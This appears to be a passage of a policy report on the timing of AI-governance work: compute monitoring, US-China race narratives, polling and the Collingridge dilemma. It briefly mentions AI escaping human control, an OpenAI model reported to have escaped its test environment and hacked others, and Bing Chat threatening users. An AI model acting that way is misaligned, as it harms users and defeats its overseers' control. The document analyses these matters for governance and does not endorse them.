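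The plan concentrates on training because training a model is much easier to watch than running one. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips. Ordering the developer to delete it wouldn't be enough, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. The best openly available models take up only about a terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary portable drive.

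Barnett identifies fifteen ways in which the plan could become harder or impossible, and judges how easily governments could reverse each of them:

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | | Chips spread to places nobody tracks; many more factories learn to make them | Developers or states fool the monitoring |
| **Limits on training** | Better algorithms; new methods that need much less training | Training across many small sites; failure of limits on research | |
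| **Dangerous models** | Someone builds one; someone releases one; someone releases AI that can survive and spread by itself | | |
| **Politics** | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; a more divided world, or war between the US and China | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Algorithmic progress may be the most urgent problem. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about two years at the lower rate, or in about seven months at the higher rate. If progress continued for long enough, somebody could train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip.

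The political column gives more reason for hope than premise 3 would suggest. Barnett expects AI companies to grow in power and to lobby against restraint, perhaps using their own AI systems to persuade the public, but he classes their influence as reversible. In his scheme, though, company influence makes states less willing to accept inspections, and without inspections somebody is more likely to build a dangerous model, which is almost impossible to undo. A company that dominates policy for only three years could therefore have a permanent effect if inspections during those years would have prevented such a model.

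Barnett makes five recommendations, none of which would halt AI:

- Find out where AI chips are, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small users to rent computing power from large data centres so that fewer chips are scattered around.
- Keep chip production in a few places by controlling exports of the machines that make chips.
- Pay for research on monitoring that can tell training from ordinary use, and that could withstand tampering by a state.
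- Require companies to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and stocks of hardware, and protect employees who speak out. Governments could add outside audits or even resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants.
- Have the US and China exchange information, for example on the locations of their largest data centres, to build enough trust for inspections later.

Some of this work has to start early for practical reasons. A chip sold this year without a way to report its location will be harder to find in 2030, and engineers need time to design monitoring that a foreign government would trust. Both are examples of Ord's serial depth, in which one stage has to wait for another.

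The general argument for haste is less precise. Barnett points out that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to recognise a model that could trigger disaster, and concludes that governments should act before they have clear warnings. That seems right for measures that take few resources. But the same reasoning would have applied in 2020 and will apply again next year, so it can't show how much more an hour of strategy work is worth today than in a year. *The Closing Window* would need estimates of how quickly each pathway is closing to show that, and it gives neither dates nor probabilities for the plan as a whole.

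### Data-centre votes and Chinese models

On the day their candidates lost in November, AI companies also suffered a more direct defeat when voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), and opponents' complaints included utility bills, water use and air pollution. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) found that the same anger helped Democrats in several important races.

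These votes count against the idea that the AI industry has been steadily getting its way. They also fit the example of the investors, since it's much easier to stop a data centre before it is built. But the measures were mostly about construction in particular places, and a company that loses in one town can look for another. Nobody voted on how to test AI models or who should control them. People who want stricter safety rules have gained possible allies, though they may lose interest if the next data centre comes with lower electricity bills.

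Customers can weaken a company's position too. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American firms, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The firms chose them because they are cheap and easy to adapt, according to The Record's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). If large customers can switch this easily, American developers are easier to replace than you would guess from their share prices.

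But the committee chairs also warned that removing the Chinese models later would take years. If they're right, it's easier to adopt a model than to get rid of it, and American firms may be exchanging one dependence for another. Open-weight models make any single company less powerful, which can make companies easier to influence, but they also make Barnett's plan harder to carry out. A government can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

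### When entrenchment is a reason to hurry

Suppose that a year's campaign would raise the chance of a good law by four percentage points now, but by only one point in 2030, because the companies will be stronger. Then the campaign is worth four times as much today. Now suppose that the companies already dominate, so that the campaign would add a tenth of a point in either year. There is no hurry, and the campaigners should probably do something else. If they expect the companies to lose strength by 2030, they should wait. (All these figures are invented.)

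An argument for working early has to show that outsiders have real influence now and are losing it, not just that AI companies are powerful. Outsiders do seem to have real influence now, since three states have passed laws on the largest models and Congress hasn't overridden them. It is much less certain that outsiders are losing influence. Companies have more money, lobbyists and shareholders than they had two years ago, but their opponents have also been winning more often. Premise 3 is right that powerful actors are gaining the means to resist change, but it doesn't yet follow that they have become harder to move.

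Even when outsiders win, one more AI strategist may not make much difference. Much of the opposition to data centres came from residents worried about their water supply. Public First spent about $15 million backing Bores, who lost. Some of that money may only have cancelled out the other side's spending, and spending more might have achieved nothing. An analyst who drafts a good reporting rule for a legislator who already wants one may have more influence than a donor who adds another million dollars to such a race.

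Entrenchment can also work in the outsiders' favour. Levinson and Sachs imagine a coalition that wants its climate policy to survive after it loses power. The coalition could create a market in emission permits, so that businesses that profit from the market will defend it. The Illinois audits might have a similar effect, because auditors who earn a living by checking AI developers every year will have a strong reason to oppose repeal. Early work on a rule of this kind is worth more than the rule's immediate effect, provided the rule is good.

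### Rules that protect the firms they regulate

Early rules can also entrench the companies that helped to write them. Legislators who want to regulate a new technology quickly need expert advice, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that the experts who understand it best often work for the dominant companies. These experts may sincerely recommend what their company already does, and the law then obliges smaller competitors to do the same. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that large AI companies might want this.

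It may not be common. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also warns of capture, notes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades, though they have often used existing rules to their advantage. Another of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that regulatory costs hardly matter as a barrier when a single training run costs a billion dollars. SB 53 turned some of the large developers' own practices into law, but its heavier duties apply to start-ups only once they are large enough to pass a high revenue threshold.

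Other proposals would help the incumbents more. The House committee chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would also shield American developers from some of their cheapest rivals. Barnett's advice to move small users from their own chips to rented ones would help governments see who is training what, but it would leave those users dependent on a few cloud companies. Those companies could then be hard to break up, because governments might rely on them to monitor AI.

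## Who shapes the public account of AI

Premise 3 also applies to ideas, since powerful actors may be gaining the means to set the narrative on AI as well as to resist new rules. *Narrative control* is the power to decide which account of AI most people and officials take for granted. A company with this control would have little need for lobbyists, because few people would propose the rules it opposed.

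Part of this power is *agenda setting*, or influencing which topics get attention. A newspaper that prints ten stories about data centres and none about AI-designed viruses affects what its readers worry about, even if every story is fair. Another part is *framing*, or choosing how to describe a topic. The same data centre can be described as an asset in a contest with China or a drain on a town's water supply. Owning or funding the channels through which people hear about AI also adds to this power.

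AI companies own some of the channels through which people get political information. Elon Musk's xAI bought the social network X in 2025, and people also use chatbots to learn about politics. In September 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC found that 21% of US adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that 10% had used it, or planned to, to decide whom to vote for. A developer could tilt its chatbot's answers about AI regulation, though owning a channel isn't evidence of doing so.

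None of this amounts to control as long as opponents can answer. An advert for light regulation is ordinary persuasion if they can run their own or mock it. Control would mean that few people hear rival accounts, or that those who do find them eccentric. Leading the Future spent heavily in South Carolina, but Annie Andrews still mocked its Senate candidate and won. She may have won mainly because it was a good year for Democrats, but the committee clearly did not control what voters heard about AI.

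### The race with China

The race with China is the best candidate for an account of AI that officials take for granted. In this account, the US and China are competing to build AI that surpasses humans, the winner will dominate the world for a long time, and anything that slows American developers helps China.

Many influential people have promoted some version of the idea that AI is a race. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), both Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic say that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI first. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Democrats have shared the idea too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who spoke privately with President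 Biden's senior officials and found that every conversation came back to China.

People have used the race to argue for several policies. OpenAI has argued that rules on using copyrighted material would damage America's prospects. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulation. Trump argued similarly this autumn against slowing AI down, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

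People who believe in an AI race don't all want the same rules. Amodei's company, Anthropic, supported California's SB 53, and Parrack's study for Forethought takes the rivalry seriously without concluding that the US has to hurry. The race account helps opponents of regulation most when nobody asks how large the American lead is or what it consists of.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh criticised the account early, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of an actual race. Talk alone can discourage cooperation and careful discussion, and it may even bring about a race if each government speeds up because it believes the other already has. An actual race can also make conflict between countries more likely and tempt developers to cut corners on safety. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which took up their argument,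 warned that a race makes precautions less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that the US-China race for dominance began as a fiction and to a large extent still is one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and in his view people in China describe AI development quite differently. The actual race to artificial general intelligence is mostly between US-based companies. He also pointed out that many promoters of the account stand to gain from it, through investments or lighter regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the account is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

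A claim can be true even if some people profit from it. China has had a national AI strategy since 2017, and Chinese companies compete hard with American ones, whatever their government thinks about superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism is strongest against the most extreme version of the claim, that China is sprinting towards superintelligence in order to rule the world.

The history of this criticism gives some reason to doubt that early work on narratives has high leverage. In the 2017 exchange, klevanoff hoped that the safety account would reach policymakers before the military one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh published their warning a year later, and the race account spread anyway. It might have spread faster without their warning, but an early warning was clearly not enough to stop it.

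### Catastrophe, normal technology and hype

A second account is that AI could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, take this possibility very seriously, and so do many safety organisations. Ortutay and Sanders report that even leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is much more optimistic. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) names all three as examples of how widely prominent experts disagree.

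Some critics object that talk of catastrophe crowds out attention to harms that are already happening. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticizes governments for setting up task forces on hypothetical future systems while laws on labour protection and algorithmic surveillance fall behind. Polls don't show this crowding out among the public. About eight in ten Americans think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers. The objection could still be right about regulators, who have limited time to deal with both.

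The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject accounts of AI as either a race to superintelligence or a coming catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades because people and firms had to adapt. They would rather make society resilient than impose drastic limits on AI development.

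An older sceptical argument depended more on what AI couldn't do. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) thought it far from certain that gradual advances in statistical methods could reproduce the breadth of human intelligence. Progress since then has weakened that argument. The point about slow adoption has held up better, and Naam's figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI give it some support.

The last account is that AI is mostly industry hype. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue this in *The AI Con* (2025), and Grba (2026) describes how speculation about superintelligence feeds corporate rhetoric. Companies benefit when investors believe their products will transform the world. But if the promises were mostly hype, we would expect forecasters to have overestimated AI, and Todd found that nearly all of them had underestimated it.

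These accounts can strengthen one another even when their supporters disagree. The 2025 scenario "AI 2027", by Kokotajlo and colleagues, warns of a catastrophe in which fear of losing to China keeps a company building more capable AI. It predicts a race but does not endorse one. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* dismisses the scenario as "speculative science fiction". But a reader who finds it convincing might conclude either that both countries should stop or that America needs to win.

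These camps were already rivals in 2023, when Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* described the debate as battles between factions, some worried about the far future, some about chatbots and deepfakes, and some interested mainly in revenue.

### How each side tests its messages

Political committees such as Leading the Future and Public First have carried these disputes into elections. Safety groups have also begun to test their messages, as advertisers do.

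Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), from two campaigning organisations and a think tank, argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about human extinction hadn't produced lasting public mobilisation. They suggested that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine, and can't connect extinction to their own lives. They then tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children did best, according to *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the study.

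Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends that arguments for safety rules start with current problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then describe an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turn to future catastrophes. In July and August, separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious reports that the sequence worked with all four groups.

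Polls can be part of a campaign too. In June AIPI, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters how they would regulate advanced AI (*AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026). It published the full wording of its questions, but it drew the sample from online panels that anyone can join. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves such panels out of its comparison of surveys because they can be badly biased. One opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, it found 3%.

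Campaigners on every side have an interest in finding that their own message works. Dial tests also record reactions as people listen, so they can't show what people will believe a month later, which matters more for deciding when to do strategy work.

### Do first messages last?

*Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) describes two experiments by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, one about the Patriot Act, the American anti-terrorism law, and the other about limits on urban growth. Some participants read arguments for and against the policy at the same time, while others read one side first and the opposite side days or weeks later. Chong and Druckman then compared the groups' opinions.

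Most people who read the two sides at different times ended up closer to the side they read last, and the effect of the first message faded. People who read the same arguments at once could weigh them against each other, and they typically ended up with different opinions from those who read them separately.

The exception was people who processed the information deliberately and formed an opinion as they read. In one experiment, the instructions prompted some participants to do this. Their opinions were more stable, and they gave more weight to the earlier message, apparently because they used their initial judgement to assess whatever came next. The other participants had to form an opinion from what they remembered, which was mostly the latest message.

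*Counter-Framing Effects*, a follow-up study by Chong and Druckman, looked at how a side should reply to a message that has already reached its audience. The best strategy depended on the audience. People who were motivated to form strong opinions at the start tended to defend them against the reply, at least under some conditions.

For AI strategy, this suggests that an early message to the general public is a poor investment unless somebody keeps repeating it. Suppose, using an invented rate, that its effect halves every month. A January advert would then lose about 99.9% of its effect by the November election, and the money would have done far more in October. An early briefing for a legislator who has to take a position on a bill is more promising, because she has a reason to form a definite opinion and may defend it later. However, Chong and Druckman didn't test legislators, and their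 experiments lasted only weeks.

Experiments on AI messages show that opinions can move, but they provide less evidence about how long the effect lasts. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus raised support for AI. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about AI's risks moved opinion in the opposite direction. Because the public responds to both kinds of message, no one firmly controls its views, and a single campaign is unlikely to settle them.

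### What Americans think in 2026

Roser compared five surveys that recruited people at random. Their questions about AI differed, but in each survey more Americans were negative than positive. In Pew's survey from June, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In an Ipsos survey from October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

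AP-NORC found that 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast in the US, and only 8% think it is developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But the question itself raises the idea of extinction, so people may say they are concerned about something they seldom think about. That would explain why concern about extinction is so common yet does so little to mobilise people.

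These views didn't develop steadily. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the share who were more concerned than excited in each year:

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Concern jumped by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT spread and many people tried a chatbot for the first time. It has hardly moved since, even though companies, political committees and safety groups have all campaigned. Perhaps their efforts cancelled out, or most people had made up their minds by the end of 2023.

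Other surveys show more movement. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled this year, especially among young adults. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. Pew's overall figure also doesn't show a change among the young. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 are now more concerned than excited about AI, the first time a majority has been. This looks more like people reacting to their own job prospects than the result of a successful campaign, though the surveys can't separate the two.

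Americans are unusually negative about AI. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about it in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Britain may be closer to the US. *UK Compass*, which combined focus groups with a survey of 2,774 adults, found strong support for more active regulation and concluded that the British public had already made up its mind.

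### Is AI becoming a party issue?

If AI becomes a dispute between parties, many people will simply adopt their party's view, and legislators will find it harder to work together. Bipartisan work on AI would then be worth more now than later. The polls give mixed evidence:

| Survey | Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| Pew, June 2026 | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% |
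| YouGov, September 2026 | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

The 2025 figures come from Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), and the YouGov figures from *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Democrats are now more worried than Republicans on every measure, and the gap is much larger on questions about how serious the risks are or how fast AI should develop. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar split over AI companies, which the two parties viewed about equally in 2024.

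But in 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned. Since then, the parties have switched places and a president from the other party has taken office. Another Pew survey, in February, fits this pattern. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively. Part of the division may therefore depend on which party holds the presidency, and it could reverse after the next presidential election.

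Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. The parties differ more over environmental harm and competition with other countries. A campaigner who wants support from both parties would do well not to mention the race with China.

Political scientists and commentators expect AI to become more partisan, but not necessarily because of AI itself. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They found that early AI policy looked bipartisan, but identified four triggers that could make a new issue partisan. Saunders predicts in *AIPolitics 19* that AI will activate familiar divisions, as trade and immigration did. If so, a bill's connection to older disputes, such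 as those over discrimination or federal power, could matter more than what people think of AI.

One reason to hurry is that bills both parties support today may be harder to pass once voters learn which position their party takes. But the reversal since 2023 shows that party positions on AI haven't settled yet.

### Why opinion may not decide policy

The AI industry doesn't control what the American public thinks about AI. It has enormous resources, and much of the public uses its products, yet more people distrust it than admire it. Only 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor's summary of the Gallup survey.

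Officials are a different audience from the public. Slightly fewer than half of Americans think it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, while eight in ten say this about human control. Yet Trump gives China as his reason for not slowing down, even though 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. The race account may never have needed public support, since many policymakers already accepted it. Even so, it doesn't win every vote. In 2025, the Senate almost unanimously rejected a ban on enforcing state AI laws, even though Cruz championed it.

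Voters who worry about AI also have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Political scientist Matt Levendusky told ScienceBlog, in *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, that the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do" and that either party could benefit. The survey he was discussing found that majorities in both parties think the government has done too little to regulate AI, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*.

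Public opinion offers little guidance on the details of AI law, even to a politician who wants to follow it. She can't infer from the public's wish to keep AI under human control whether a law should cover models trained with 10^25 operations or 10^26, or who should pay the auditors. The companies' own experts may well end up answering those questions. Public concern has been around 50% for four years running, so another hour spent raising it probably adds little. Using that hour to turn the concern into a clause that a legislator can use may add much more, especially if she sees it before the companies send her theirs.

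## Acting before enough is known

Getting a clause to a legislator before the companies do achieves little if the clause is bad. The case for working now assumes that people already know enough to push in a good direction (premise 4). The best-known reason to doubt this comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. He argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what to change. Once the harm is clear, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his short version, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

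Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 people could have changed how cars were designed and used quite easily, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. These problems are now well known, but change is hard.

In *A Moving Target*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht describes a similar case in the drafting of the EU's AI Act. The drafters first focused on finished AI systems. When general-purpose models became more important, they added rules based on the computing power used in training. Developers soon found that they could also improve results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers, which a training threshold doesn't measure.

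Collingridge's dilemma doesn't challenge premise 2. Half of it is a version of that premise, since Collingridge also thought that things become harder to change over time. Someone who accepts the dilemma can agree that AI institutions are settling fast and still think that today's advocates are guessing, so more evidence of settling won't change their mind. To persuade such a person, advocates would have to show that their proposals are better than guesses, or that wrong guesses do little damage.

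### Knowledge comes in degrees

Taken literally, the dilemma implies that nobody can ever control a technology well. The environmental law professor Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, replies that industrial countries have greatly reduced pollution and made flying very safe. In many of these cases the technology was new but the harm was familiar. A new kind of engine, for example, still gives off gases that chemists understand. Governments usually acted late, after millions of dirty cars were already on the road, and supporters of regulation often failed in their first attempt or two. They could still succeed later because the damage built up gradually. Parson accepts that this pattern counts as success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

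Nuclear power was Collingridge's clearest case of the dilemma, but Parson thinks it has a very good safety record. Engineers couldn't foresee every way a reactor might fail, so they added several layers of protection. They could do this because there were few plants, competent organisations ran them, and hardly anyone opposed strict control.

Parson puts AI among the hard cases because the name covers so many different activities that rules can easily miss their target. But only a few companies train the largest models, and they do it in big data centres, so rules for them have something in common with rules for reactors, while rules for everyday uses of AI have to cover millions of people doing different things. The dilemma should therefore be milder for laws on the largest developers, although these laws have many more opponents than nuclear safety rules did.

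Croy adds that people are rarely completely ignorant. Nobody in 1990 could foresee everything that electric cars would do, but they could forecast far more than anyone in 1908. Similarly, someone drafting an AI law today can foresee much more than someone drafting one in 2014 could, though she will presumably know more in 2030.

Collingridge put little faith in forecasts. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it at little expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe several ways to do this, such as keeping more than one option open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and avoiding high fixed costs. In AI policy, a reporting rule that expires after three years is much easier to correct than a national laboratory that costs $50 billion.

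But flexibility takes resources, and Croy objects that nobody can tell early on how much of it to aim for. In 1908 nobody could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution, because they had neither the foresight nor the instruments. Some mistakes are also hard to notice. Genus and Stirling mention the main scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings resulted in a wrong limit for safe exposure. A limit is easy to change, but somebody first has to find out that it's wrong, which is harder when one expert dominates the field.

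Genus and Stirling also complain that Collingridge said little about who should take part in these decisions, or how weaker groups could influence them. This matters for AI because if a rule is easy to correct, whoever has the most influence at the time can easily change it, and that may be AI companies.

### When waiting pays

Suppose that the right rule is worth 100 and a wrong one is worth −50. Advocates have a 60% chance of choosing the right rule now and a 90% chance in a few years. Let w be the chance that the choice will still be open then, and suppose that they get nothing if it has closed. (All the figures are invented.) The expected values are:

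Acting now: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40

Waiting: w × (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50) = 85w

Waiting is better if w is above 40/85, or about 0.47. So it can be right to wait even if the advocates are more likely than not to miss their chance.

Now suppose that rules are easy to revise, so a wrong one loses only 10 before somebody fixes it. Acting now is then worth 56 and waiting is worth 89w, so waiting is better only if w is above 0.63. Collingridge's remedy makes acting early more attractive.

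However, opponents can revise good rules just as easily. Suppose they have years to weaken an early rule, so that the right rule is worth only 70 on average if it passes now, but still 100 if it passes later. Acting now is then worth 0.6 × 70 − 0.4 × 10 = 38, and the threshold falls to 0.43, which is lower than it was when mistakes did more harm. If an early success loses just a quarter or so of its value, that loss cancels the whole benefit of less harmful mistakes.

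Advocates therefore face a tradeoff between making a law easy to correct and making it last, though they can sometimes choose who may revise it and in which direction. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the threshold would be easy to correct if it covered too many models and hard to correct if it covered too few.

The 90% figure also depends on somebody learning something in the meantime. If nobody does, the chance of choosing correctly stays at 60%, and waiting is worth 40w, which is at most 40.

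Nobody knows w for AI laws in general, but it seems to vary between provisions. Illinois adopted yearly outside audits less than two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required them, so the choice about audits stayed open. But the definition of a frontier model spread from state to state and is now hard to change. Someone unsure about audits in 2024 may have lost little by waiting, while someone with a better definition in mind had good reason to propose it then.

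### What the first window cost

Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that acting early had badly hurt AI safety advocates. When ChatGPT drew politicians' attention to AI in late 2022, these advocates saw a rare chance to change policy. But most of the harms they feared, such as AI help with bioterrorism or large cyberattacks, hadn't appeared yet, so they were asking for rules on systems that didn't exist.

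To justify strict rules, advocates had to describe vivid dangers. They usually hedged carefully, but Leicht thinks the hedges got lost in short meetings and press coverage. Some officials came to think AI-designed pathogens were a more urgent danger than they were. When later evidence suggested that the models of the time posed limited biological risks, advocates who had relied on this example lost credibility, even though they may still have been right about future models.

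Supporters of SB 1047 also acquired organised opponents. A rule against future risks creates paperwork immediately but doesn't noticeably improve anyone's life for years. Critics in universities and smaller companies mostly kept opposing the bill even after its supporters made concessions. Leicht expected these critics to be more effective next time because they now knew each other and their best arguments.

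Alliances also had drawbacks. European advocates mainly wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models, but when the whole act was in danger, they ended up defending all of it, including parts that industry and right-wing parties disliked. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which made it easier for opponents to portray the bill as an attempt to slow the use of AI.

Later events support Leicht only in part. The opposition did become much better funded, as Leading the Future's spending shows, but AI companies might well have funded such a campaign even if nobody had proposed SB 1047. And the opponents didn't stop SB 53, a weaker bill that built on SB 1047. The early campaign may have brought about a modest law sooner while strengthening opposition to the next one, and it's hard to say whether that was worth it.

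Leicht thinks advocates should have pushed harder if they believed they would never get another chance. He also accepts that his argument against acting early is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous in sudden jumps, because there might be no smaller harms to persuade people first.

Advocates can also lose credibility by naming dates. In his essay for Forethought, Ord observes that most people treat a predicted year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because so many news outlets reported the "AI 2027" scenario as a firm prediction, although Kokotajlo and his colleagues meant it as an illustration. The complaints could also hurt others in the same community. In their latest forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland consider an eventful 2027 more likely. But even when a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives events a 50% chance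 of happening by a certain year, half of them won't have happened by then. Ord's solution is to give people the whole range of dates.

### Leaving the first draft to others

Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* also contains a good argument against waiting. He explains that advocates succeeded in 2023 largely because they shaped politicians' first impressions of AI. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met prominent advocates repeatedly, and these meetings led to the British safety institute and the summit at Bletchley Park. Politicians at the time knew they understood little about AI, so they welcomed experts who could explain it. By early 2025, many thought they understood it, and their aides could look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Advocates who had waited until then would have had fewer mistakes on their record, but they would have missed the period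 when politicians were probably easiest to persuade.

Calls to wait for evidence can also be a way to avoid regulation. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compare recent statements about AI with ones from the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries used scientific uncertainty to delay action. They mainly argue that companies control much of the evidence, so a government that waits for it before requiring disclosure may wait a long time. They don't claim that everyone who asks for evidence is acting in bad faith.

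In the earlier calculation, advocates get nothing if the choice closes, but somebody else's rule will often be in force by then. If that rule is always wrong, waiting is worth 85w − 50(1 − w), which is better than acting now only if w is above 0.67. If the other group chooses rightly half the time, its rule is worth 25 on average, and waiting is better whenever w is above 0.25. Advocates who expect a company's lobbyists to write the first draft therefore have much more reason to hurry than those who expect a competent agency to write it.

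Rival drafts of a national AI law already exist. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) predicted in January that Congress would have a brief opportunity to pass one after the November midterms, before presidential candidates start campaigning on AI in late 2027. He expected legislators to act mainly to be seen doing something, with no guarantee that the result would be good. He therefore urged safety advocates to spend 2026 developing proposals that fit what politicians already cared about, such as child safety and jobs. If he's right, the opportunity may open shortly after the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and people who start drafting only once Congress is negotiating will probably be too late.

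### Work that tolerates ignorance

Reporting duties are useful under many views of where AI is going. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which became the basis for SB 53, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended making companies disclose more, protecting whistleblowers and collecting reports of harm. In an earlier article, Bommasani and his coauthors had asked for strong evidence before governments commit to far-reaching rules. Casper and colleagues attacked that article, partly because five of its seventeen authors had not disclosed ties to industry, but they also want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence. People who disagree about how long to wait for stricter laws can still agree on much of what to do first.

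Such rules could have helped researchers in 2023, when users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so outside researchers learned much less than they might have. Knowing what causes such problems is what would raise a 60% chance of choosing the right rule to 90%.

Governments can also hire expert staff before they know exactly what the staff will regulate. Leicht thinks founding safety institutes was the best use of the first window, because they built expertise and met far less resistance than binding rules did. Parson would go further and give technical bodies more authority to tighten, loosen or redirect early controls. He concedes that this would move some power from elected legislators to experts. It would also make those experts' independence from the companies more important.

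Review clauses let legislators act on a guess and revisit it later. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to plan for changing what a threshold measures as well as its value, since computing power may become a poor guide to what a model can do. SB 53's yearly recommendation to the legislature is a weak form of review because legislators are free to ignore it.

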